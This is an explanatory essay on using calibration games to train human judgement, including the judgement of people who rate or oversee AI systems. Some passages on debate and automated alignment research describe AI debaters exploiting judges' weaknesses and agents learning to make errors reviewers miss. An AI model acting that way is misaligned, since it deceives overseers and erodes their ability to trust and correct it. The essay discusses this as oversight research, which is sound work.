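# Training Human Judgement with Games: Rationality, Calibration and Feedback for AI

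## What it means to train judgement with games

Judgement training is practice at working out what is likely to be true and how sure to be of it. One form uses games in which players do short tasks with known answers, get a score for each response and see where they went wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of practice since at least the 1950s, and hobbyists and companies have since turned it into software and courses. Some people have also proposed using it to train those whose judgements help train AI systems.

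A round of the simplest such game begins with a question with two possible answers. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) gives the example of whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The player picks Suez and says how sure she is, on a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. She says 80%. Suez is right, so she gains some points. If she had been wrong, she would have lost points, and the loss would have been larger the more confident she was. The game then records the result with her other 80% answers.

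Nobody can learn much about her from that one round. The record becomes informative only once it is long. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed some of their participants the records of two invented players, Paul and Baruch, each with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Paul: right | Baruch: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 18 (60%) |
| 60% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) |
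| 70% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 8 (80%) |
| 75% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 13 (65%) |
| 90% | 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) |
| 100% | 20 | 20 (100%) | 16 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident, they are right about 80% of the time. Paul is perfectly calibrated. Baruch knows just as many answers, but his confidence matches his accuracy only when he says he is 90% sure.

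Overconfidence is a player's average stated confidence minus the share of their answers that are right. A player can have an overconfidence of zero and still be poorly calibrated. Baruch was wrong on a fifth of the answers he called certain, but he was also too modest about his guesses. The two errors cancel, so his average confidence over all 100 answers is 72%, which equals his share of right answers.

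Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Paul's confidence averages 77% on his right answers and 59% on his wrong ones. Baruch's averages 74% and 67%, a much smaller gap.

Forecasts can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, repeat a hypothetical case of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are useless. Forecasts can also discriminate despite poor calibration. A doctor who announces "certainly a boy" or "certainly a girl" and is often wrong is badly overconfident, but parents still learn something from him if boys are born more often after he says "boy" than after he says "girl".

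Most people are overconfident, at least on questions of moderate difficulty, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff report that people are typically right 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. In their own experiment, 71 people recruited through a student newspaper answered 200 trivia questions, and all but five were overconfident to some degree. About half had first received three typed pages explaining probability and calibration, which made no detectable difference. This was a small study of one kind of question, but it suggests that people may need practice because explanation alone is not enough to improve their calibration.

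### Calibration as one part of rationality

Psychologists use the word "rationality" for both belief and action. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that fit the available evidence, and instrumental rationality as choosing the action that suits one's goals and beliefs. Overconfidence about one's own knowledge is one of fourteen examples they list of what psychologists study under these headings. Others include overweighting short-term rewards and judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side.

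One of their test problems shows how badly people can do at other parts of rational thinking. A virus infects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely is he to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 others test positive by mistake, which makes the chance about one in 51. A player with a perfect record on canals and capitals could easily answer 95%, because her practice didn't teach her to start with how rare the disease is. Stanovich and West later outlined a fuller test of rational thinking, which has 20 subtests according to its funder, the John Templeton Foundation. A calibration game exercises a small part of that range, and games that teach people to avoid particular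 biases exercise other parts.

### Games and their feedback

A task is game-like here if it has many short rounds, a score and quick feedback. Sometimes the difficulty also rises as players improve. Quick feedback matters because everyday life rarely provides it. *Increasing the accuracy of our judgments* notes that the outcomes people most want to predict are often complex and hard to judge afterwards, and introduces an app with thousands of questions, immediate feedback and a chart of the player's progress.

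Designs vary a good deal. In *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, Critch describes a game that he and two others built in 2012 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The game generates two-choice questions from lists, such as rich people and their net worths, so that players think about the facts and not about whether the question is a trick. The forum post *List of Probability Calibration Exercises* links to fifteen such exercises, many of them no longer maintained. In a comment on the post, the maker of a newer app says it offers five true-or-false questions a day, with points and badges. *Quantified Intuitions* presents two other formats. In one, players give a range that they think contains a number; in the other, they forecast events that have already happened but whose outcome they do not know.

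"Feedback" can mean at least three things, and the experiments are hard to understand without distinguishing them. Outcome feedback means telling people the right answer after each question. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an early experiment in which people answered 35 general-knowledge questions, and half of them learned after the first five which answers had been right. People got about half of those five wrong, so those who received feedback mostly learned about their errors, and they were less overconfident on the remaining 30.

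Performance feedback means telling people how their confidence compares with how often they are right. In *Thinking without knowing*, a study of confidence about blackjack strategy, the experimenters drew each participant a graph of the share of right answers at each level of confidence, and spent about a minute going through it. A participant might learn that 85% of the answers she had called certain were right.

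Environmental feedback teaches people about the subject matter or the cues that predict the right answer. Stone and Opel give the example of telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia, which teaches her about pneumonia but not about her own judgement.

Stone and Opel expected these differences to matter. A doctor who hears that only 75% of her "90%" diagnoses were right can lower her numbers, but she is no better at telling which patients are ill. If she instead learns about the fever, she can sort her patients better but may stay just as overconfident. Experimenters can give people one kind of feedback and withhold the others. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, went further and gave some forecasters figures on their calibration and others figures on their discrimination. Most games mix outcome and performance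 feedback, which is sensible in a game but makes it hard to tell which kind caused any improvement.

### Transfer, and what a better score can hide

Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from those practised. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as questions about rivers after practice on questions about canals. Far transfer is improvement on dissimilar tasks, such as medical diagnosis after practice on trivia. There is no sharp line between the two, but the case for this kind of training depends on far transfer, because few people need to be well calibrated about trivia such as canals.

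Critch sees only "some hope" that practice in one domain will help in another. He reasons that events vary endlessly but the feelings people use to judge how sure they are, such as being nervous or relaxed about an answer, recur, so a player who learns how reliable those feelings are might apply the lesson anywhere. The evidence is mixed. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest transfer to several related tasks and none to two others. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* reports a more encouraging result. One group received feedback on how well their confidence matched their performance over eight sessions of a perceptual task, and their gains extended to a memory task they had never practised.

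Even within the game, a better score can mislead, because it also depends on chance and difficulty. Chance can change it considerably. According to a comment under the *List of Probability Calibration Exercises*, a perfectly calibrated person who answers 25 questions at 70% confidence could easily get 60% or 80% of them right (the standard deviation is about nine percentage points). Difficulty matters because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which some participants studied samples of European and American handwriting before trying to tell them apart. They got 71% right, against 51% for people without the lesson. Their calibration also improved, but the experimenters attributed this to the task having become easier. For the same reason, a player's calibration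 can look worse as a game gets harder, even if her skill has not changed.

People can also improve their calibration by becoming less confident about everything, which is easier than learning to judge their own knowledge. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours, with practice tests and feedback throughout. All the test questions were about the populations of cities. When the analysts had to give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure, they began overconfident and improved markedly. When they had to judge true-or-false statements, they began underconfident and the course made them more so. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to one, but this average is misleading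 because the two errors cancelled each other, as Baruch's did. The analysts who improved more on one task also didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, and note that it would have appeared highly effective if they had used only the ranges.

### Human judgements as training data

Human judgements enter the training of AI systems mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, raters, the people whose judgements of AI outputs developers use to train or test a system, review a model's outputs, often by choosing which of two versions of a conversation they prefer. Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to predict which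 outputs people will prefer. Finally, they train the first model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model replaces the raters in this step.

The reward model therefore learns any consistent mistake the raters make, and the final step then favours outputs that exploit it. Casper and colleagues report that raters hurry because they are often paid by the item, and that they may approve wrong answers that sound confident. They also cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A choice between two replies does not record whether the rater was sure or guessing. A trustworthy statement of confidence could add that information, but it could not add knowledge the rater lacks. Casper and colleagues class carelessness as a fault that better methods could reduce, but they consider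 people's inability to evaluate difficult work a fundamental limit of the approach.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. Researchers often study these methods by asking participants, called judges, to decide whether an AI's answer is right, either on their own or after hearing arguments about it.

### Kinds of evidence

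Experiments that randomly assign people to practise or not can show that calibration exercises, or games that teach people to avoid biases, caused a change. They usually measure that change over hours or weeks, on questions the experimenter chose. A study with no untrained group, such as Kelly and Mandel's, provides weaker evidence because people may answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the course.

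In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probabilities of future political and economic events, which tests their judgement on questions whose answers they can't look up. If the organisers also assign training at random, they can estimate its effect, but only among volunteers who like forecasting enough to enter.

Observational evidence covers much longer periods of practice. Kelly and Mandel name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups who get timely feedback and are very well calibrated. But nobody assigned these people to practise, so some of them may already have been well calibrated when they started. About a third of the participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiments used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

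Experiments in which people judge AI answers are the closest to a rater's actual work. They can measure how often people accept a wrong answer and how confident they are when they do, but they are evidence about game training only if some of the judges have had that training.

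## The proposals and the reasoning behind them

The proposals come from two groups. Members of online rationality communities want to reason better themselves, and have mostly discussed what to practise and how to tell whether it works. Some AI safety researchers want the people who supervise AI systems to make better judgements, and have asked whether training could help.

### Practice for one's own reasoning

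Raemon (2023), in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, argues that hard problems are hard because people get poor feedback on how they are handling them. In a feedback loop, someone tries something, sees the result and adjusts. A commenter on the post distinguishes three properties of such loops. Speed is how soon the result arrives. An archer, for example, sees where the arrow lands within a second or two. Noise is how much chance obscures the result, which is the main difficulty in high-frequency trading. Richness is how much you can learn from the result. Feedback on forecasts is slow, because an answer may take months or years, and it lacks richness, because each answer is little more than a yes or no. Forecasters can make it richer by writing down their reasons, so that they can check the whole argument when the answer comes.

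Raemon complains that existing training has either good feedback or relevance, but not both. Quick and reliable exercises, such as calibration games, are only loosely related to the problems people care about. More relevant measures, such as whether workshop attendees go on to do impressive things, take a long time to produce results and often depend more on luck and circumstances than on the workshop.

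His answer is to focus on improving the exercises themselves. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles needing little formal mathematics. Solvers take as long as they need to become 95% confident of an answer, check it, and then consider how they could have solved the puzzle better. They grade themselves mainly on whether they learned something new about how to think. Over a longer period, they check whether they are getting better at the puzzles and at their jobs. They then look for exercises closer to their jobs, or identify skills they lack at work and design exercises for those.

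In a calibration game, a player who half-remembers the length of the Suez Canal should say 60% and move on, but Raemon's solver has to keep thinking until he can honestly say 95%, so he also practises finding the gaps in his reasoning. His exercise produces far fewer answers than a calibration game, though, so chance distorts the record more. For example, someone whose true accuracy is 85% has about a 40% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 puzzles right.

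When he wrote the post, Raemon had tested the method for only a couple of weeks and thought it too early to say whether it worked. He sketched an experiment to find out. A large group would work in random order through several very different kinds of problem, each taking between a couple of hours and a couple of days. As they worked, they would predict whether their current approach was going to succeed. The experimenters would then compare people who met a given kind of problem late in the programme with people who met it early, and both with a group who did not take part. If the late group did better, they must have learned something from the other kinds of problem. This would test far transfer directly, but the ideal version would take a few months.

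Another commenter objects that this approach suits engineering better than young sciences. An engineer knows what she is trying to build and can measure how close she is. Darwin, like almost all naturalists of his time, assumed that species were permanent, so he didn't set out to test whether they change. Practice on questions that someone else had formulated would not have helped him find that question, and people who insist on clear feedback may settle too early on whatever they can measure. Raemon replies that he is proposing a way to train, and that it need not dictate how people do research. He also thinks researchers already drift towards problems with clear feedback, and that learning to invent better feedback would give them an alternative. The objection seems weaker for people who rate AI outputs, because somebody else has usually chosen the question.

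A simpler suggestion is a "LeetCode for rationality", named after a website where programmers solve short coding problems and see how others solved them. Users would look for biases in realistic scenarios, make predictions from limited data and state how confident they are in each answer. They might get good at the site's kind of problem and little else, which can also happen to programmers on LeetCode.

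*To improve Rationality, create Situations*, an essay by a designer of data-analysis puzzles, raises a more basic doubt about games that target known biases. Much of the psychological research on biases may be wrong. Even a sound finding about people in general may not hold for a particular player. Kelly and Mandel's analysts, for instance, did not need a course that lowered their confidence on true-or-false questions. Some biases may also offset others, so removing one could make a person's judgement worse.

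The essay proposes building situations in which players don't know beforehand which error will hurt them. A half-hour class on the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with a bad plan because of what one has already spent on it) may teach people to avoid the fallacy only in that kind of class. A better exercise would make that mistake one of several possible ones, and would also penalise the opposite mistake of abandoning plans too readily. Players would also have to use their answer instead of stopping once they had it.

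Ordinary games rarely work like this. Their designers mostly aim for fun, and difficult strategy games usually take a huge amount of time. Many games also display false probabilities to avoid frustrating players, and the essay's author knows of only one recent mainstream strategy game that shows the true ones. This is a serious flaw for calibration, because players who trust the displayed numbers learn the wrong frequencies. Everyday life is also poor training, because important decisions are rare and nobody reveals the rules at the end. These arguments about design are sensible, but they do not show that purpose-built situations would teach people more. The author's own puzzles also require data-analysis skills, so people without them can only watch.

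### From superforecasters to superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) ask whether training could improve the judgement of people who supervise AI. They focus on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the debaters only to win. The hope is that honesty will be the best way to win, because an honest opponent can expose a lie.

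Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to recognise that each point is relevant when a debater raises it, without having thought of it herself. This is why debate might let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

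Debate could also go wrong if the judge ignores evidence against her existing views. She would reward debaters for confirming those views, and training would make the debaters better at it. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that debate would correct a judge's mistakes and extend her reasoning if her ability is above some threshold, but would make her mistakes worse if it is below. They call this model "only intuition" and say it could fail if the region between the two outcomes is very wide, or if the threshold varies so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

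If there is a sharp threshold, the value of training depends on where people start. A small improvement could matter a great deal for a judge just below the threshold but very little for one far below it. The average gain across trainees would then be a poor guide to whether the training had made debate safe to use.

The case for trying to improve human judgement comes from forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. Irving and Askell note that these "superforecasters" succeeded partly by using particular methods, improved with practice and did better still in teams, and that brief training also helped ordinary forecasters. They hope researchers could similarly find, train or assemble "superjudges".

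The analogy is weak because forecasters eventually learn what happened, while a judge might never find out that a debater fooled her, since debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answer. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. This makes it possible to train judges and measure their skill, but it assumes that the skill carries over to questions nobody can answer. They say they would have little confidence in debate without such transfer, but they are somewhat hopeful about it because the ability to evaluate arguments could transfer even where expert knowledge does not.

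The second difficulty is that debaters learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, whereas world events don't change in response to a forecaster's. Irving and Askell therefore want to know how well judges do against debaters who play as well as possible. Tests against debaters who lie badly would make both the judges and their training look better than they are.

Irving and Askell list training as one of several options. Developers could also select good judges and remove bad ones, restrict debates to formats that people find easier to judge, or put judges into teams. But training may be hard to avoid if the work needs very large numbers of people. Irving and Askell cannot rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people to judge millions of short interactions, and a developer who needs that many can't rely only on the rare person with exceptional judgement.

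### What a learner gains from better labels

Suppose eleven raters each have a 70% chance of choosing the right answer, and their mistakes are independent. The majority then has about a 92% chance of being right. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite. A majority vote can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones, but it can also make weakly bad judgements worse.

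Shared mistakes do not average out in this way. Suppose the raters are still right 70% of the time overall, but one question in five contains a trap. Each rater has a 30% chance of being right on the trap questions and an 80% chance on the rest. The majority is now right about 81% of the time. Hiring more raters would not help, because the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong on the trap questions.

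Real raters seem to share many of their mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 90% of the time, so most of the gain that independence would have brought was missing. The raters may have found the same sentences hard, or fallen for the same misleading evidence.

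The same reasoning applies when a reward model learns from the labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater as someone who either considers an item carefully or picks between the answers at random. If 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A but 30% of all labels are random, 71% of the labels will favour A (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). A reward model trained on enough of these labels would underestimate how strongly people prefer A, but would still learn that they prefer it. But if most careful raters make the same mistake, the model will learn that mistake too.

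Developers can deal with random slips by collecting more labels, although that costs money, and Liu and colleagues report error rates above 20% in many preference datasets. More labels don't fix mistakes that raters share, so teaching raters to notice a trap most of them fall for is worth more than making each of them a little less careless.

Confidence can add information that a majority vote throws away. Suppose three raters compare answers A and B, and before hearing from them we think each answer equally likely to be right. Two raters say A with 60% confidence, and the third says B with 90% confidence. A majority vote picks A. If the raters are independent and well calibrated, we can do better by turning each confidence into odds and multiplying:

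| Rater | Choice | Confidence | Odds that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 60% | 60 to 40, or 1.5 |
| Second | A | 60% | 60 to 40, or 1.5 |
| Third | B | 90% | 10 to 90, or about 0.11 |

The product is 0.25, or odds of one to four, so the probability that A is right is 20%. This is usually calculated by adding the logarithms of the odds, here about 0.41, 0.41 and −2.20. A positive total means A is more likely to be right, and a negative total means B is. The third rater outweighs the other two because 90% confidence is much stronger evidence than 60%.

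But that holds only if she is right 90% of the time when she says 90%. If her record shows that she is right only 60% of the time, her odds for A are 40 to 60. That cancels out one of the other raters' judgements and raises the probability of A to 60%, which reverses the label.

The label changes only if she is very overconfident, with her "90%" answers right less than about 69% of the time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's typical figure for moderately difficult questions was 75%, which would put the probability of A at 43%. The pooled answer would still be B, but by a much smaller margin than the raw numbers give. Claims of certainty are more dangerous, because a rater who says 100% has infinite odds and, under this rule, overrides any number of colleagues who say less than 100%.

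Fixing this may not require training. If a developer knows that a rater is right only 60% of the time when she says "90%", the developer can enter 60% in the calculation. This correction requires a record of her answers to questions with known solutions, but so does a calibration game. The correction can't improve her discrimination, which is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Training would have to improve that, or the judgements themselves, to offer much more than the correction does.

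### The AI Security Institute's agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has taken up several of these ideas. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, it asks how to keep systematic human error out of the training of AI models. It asks whether developers should weight raters' choices by confidence, either by giving less influence to a rater's hesitant choices or by giving less influence to raters who are badly calibrated. It also asks whether pooling the weighted choices of several raters would help, and whether raters should discuss their preferences before recording them. Discussion could expose a shared mistake or create one, since raters who have talked to each other are no longer independent.

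AISI's list of problems under systematic human error does not include training raters, although AISI says Irving and Askell's paper inspired the list. The closest item is whether people can learn how much time to give each choice. In theory, they should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, because extra thought changes little in either case.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement that varies with context, conflicting values, limited attention, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and people's inability to verify work beyond their expertise. It calls for research on amplifying human judgements so that they stay reliable as AI systems do more, but its abstract does not mention training either. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive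 Science of AI Alignment*, three of the same researchers, with others, ask how the field should "interpret and correct for biases in human feedback". Like the weighting of confidence, that correction could happen after people have given their judgements, without changing how they make them.

### Objections and alternatives

Calibration games don't teach specialist knowledge, such as pharmacology, that some questions may require. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether an injury was medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

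Practice might stop a rater's ignorance from counting as evidence. A rater who says 50% contributes even odds to the pooled calculation and leaves the result unchanged, whereas one who guesses and says 80% can make it worse. Irving and Askell similarly suggest training judges to understand where they are uncertain, so that developers can stop AI systems from pretending to answer questions that people cannot judge. But if every rater says 50%, the developer has no label and must find experts, break the question into easier parts or leave it out.

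A second objection concerns what AI agents learn from raters' judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines plans to have AI agents carry out research on AI safety. Much of this research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, if reviewers catch nine in ten arithmetic slips but only one in ten omissions of awkward evidence, training will discourage the slips far more than the omissions. Better-trained reviewers would remove more kinds of error, but the agents would still learn to make the kinds that reviewers missed.

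Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, are less hopeful about training than Irving was in his 2019 work. They list "carefully selecting and training judges", better interfaces and structured deliberation as ways to improve human judgement, but consider such measures probably insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited. The measures can still be useful, because the alternatives they discuss, such as debate, divide a hard question into easier ones that people still have to judge, and they expect people to disagree about some of those as well.

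One of their suggestions for further research is also close to a training game. One team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. The aim is to learn which errors escape detection, but reviewers could also practise on the same papers and learn afterwards what they had missed. A commenter on Raemon's post criticises physics puzzles for lacking an opponent, which this exercise would provide.

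Such practice would need continual updating, because the errors change as the models do. Somebody would also have to check the reviewers' approvals against a separate measure of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) requires this for any use of approval in oversight, and a good score on an old set of hidden errors would not meet the requirement. The same paper notes that developers are turning to AI feedback for economic reasons, which gives human raters fewer chances to correct anything, however well they judge.

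Some critics doubt that making people more accurate is the right goal. In the comments on *Human-AI Complementarity*, a blog post about the Google DeepMind research, Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, suggests that "carefully selected and trained humans" could deliberate over questions about values, and that an AI could turn their answers into draft principles for its own behaviour. A commenter named Charlie replies that this is doomed as a main strategy. He argues that people's conclusions about values shift with what they have been reading and how someone frames the question, so it is unclear what a more accurate answer would be. He would prefer AI systems to learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. His argument is persuasive for questions of value, but it has much less force for factual ones, such as whether a summary misstates its source,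 because the answer does not depend on what the rater has been reading.

#### Paying and monitoring raters

Developers could also spend the money on getting raters to try harder. Liu and colleagues study how to check raters' work and pay them according to the result. Comparing a rater's choices with those made by an expert works poorly for preferences, because two people may legitimately prefer different answers. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's choices are consistent with one another.

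They then compare two kinds of contract. One pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass the check, and the other raises pay steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it could observe quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks as the company checks more items. When pay rises steadily with quality, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of items checked, so checking four times as many items cuts it to a quarter. With the fixed bonus, it is proportional to 1/√(n log n), so the same increase cuts it to slightly less than half.

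Bonuses of this kind encourage raters to be careful. In their model, a careless rater answers at random and a careful one reports a real preference. But a careful rater who always falls for confident-sounding falsehoods would look perfectly consistent and earn the full bonus. Monitoring and pay therefore work well against random errors, which developers can also reduce by collecting more labels, but poorly against errors that raters share. Training would have to reduce those shared errors to be worthwhile.

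#### Giving raters AI assistance

AI assistance is a stronger competitor, because it can supply knowledge that raters lack. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI system that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human judgements for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the human raters could also see the evidence the AI had found.

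Raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only the search results and quotations did not. Google DeepMind researchers had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it and so contribute nothing.

More recent results are less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe actions by AI agents and deceptive behaviour. They tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI, with reasons, in random order. In the second, the AI divided the task into parts, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

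Overall accuracy hardly changed. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. But on questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind of help, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. It rose on questions the AI got right. With help, the raters agreed with the AI more often, so they corrected fewer of its mistakes. The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. Still, correcting the AI's mistakes is the main reason to ask a person, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

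These figures compare assistance with no assistance, so they don't show whether an hour of training would help raters more than an hour of assisted work. They do suggest that training and assistance interact. Jain and colleagues found that as raters improved with practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people and AI systems do better together when people learn the strengths and weaknesses of each. Players could practise this directly in a game that shows them a series of AI answers, some of them wrong, and scores them on which they accept and which they overrule.

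## How a calibration game turns answers into scores

A calibration game needs a rule for turning each answer and the player's stated confidence into points. Players adapt to the rule, and under some rules that seem natural, their best strategy is to exaggerate their confidence.

### Rules that reward honesty

Suppose a player has picked the Suez Canal and thinks there is a 70% chance that she is right. The simplest rule gives her points equal to the probability she assigned to the correct answer. If she says 70%, she gets 0.7 points when she is right and 0.3 when she is wrong, which averages 0.58. If she says 100%, she gets one point or nothing, which averages 0.70. Every increase in stated confidence raises her average, so she scores best by claiming to be certain of any answer she thinks more likely than not. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds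 likewise say that forecasters should predict only 0% or 100% under this rule.

Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. A player who says 70% is penalised 0.09 when she is right and 0.49 when she is wrong. If she is right 70% of the time, her average penalty is 0.21. If she said 100% instead, her penalty would be 0 when right and 1 when wrong, for an average of 0.30.

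To see why honesty always wins, let *p* be the chance she really believes in and *q* the chance she states. Her expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She cannot change the last term by stating a different number. The squared term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by saying exactly what she believes.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true. The table shows what each rule gives her on average if she is right 70% of the time:

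| Stated confidence | Linear reward (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

Both proper rules give only a small penalty for answers close to the honest one. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that being ten percentage points off worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 on average, whatever the true probability. The logarithmic rule penalises errors much more heavily near certainty. Under that rule, the average penalty for saying 99% when the truth is 95% is about 13 times the penalty for saying 59% when the truth is 55%.

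One wrong answer at 100% confidence permanently ruins a logarithmic score. Some people consider this a defect. MacKay replies that the penalty is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome also has nothing left to bet.

With three or more possible outcomes, the two rules can also rank people differently. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana at football. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second put more probability on the win, but the first gets the better Brier score because that score also depends on how the remaining probability was split between the draw and the loss. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so it ranks the second forecaster higher. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* argues for the logarithmic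 rule partly because it is the only proper rule with this property. The difference in ranking disappears when a question has only two possible answers, as in most calibration games.

### What a Brier score is made of

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. To pull these apart, group a player's answers by stated confidence. The score then splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

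Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers, averaged over all answers. Discrimination, in this formula, is the squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers multiplied by the overall share of wrong answers.

A hypothetical player, Nora, answers 100 questions. She gives 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 35 right. She gives 60% confidence on the other 50 and gets 30 right. She is well calibrated at 60% but badly overconfident at 90%, where she is right only 70% of the time. Overall she gets 65% right, so her uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Her calibration error is half of 0.2², or 0.02, because only half of her answers are miscalibrated. The share she gets right in each group is five percentage points from her overall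 share, so her discrimination is 0.05², or 0.0025. Her Brier score is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

Her answers stay the same in every row below, and only the confidence she states changes:

| What Nora says | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2450 |
| 80% and 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2350 |
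| 65% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2250 |

Nora can improve her score by lowering her confidence everywhere. Taking ten points off every answer helps, even though it makes her calibration worse on the answers she used to call 60%. Saying 65% every time helps more. She is then perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her confidence to tell which answers to trust. Someone who saw only her score fall from 0.245 to 0.2275 might think she had become a better judge of her own knowledge, when she had stopped distinguishing between her answers. The best she can do with these two groups is to say 70% and 60%, which improves her score by only another 0.0025.

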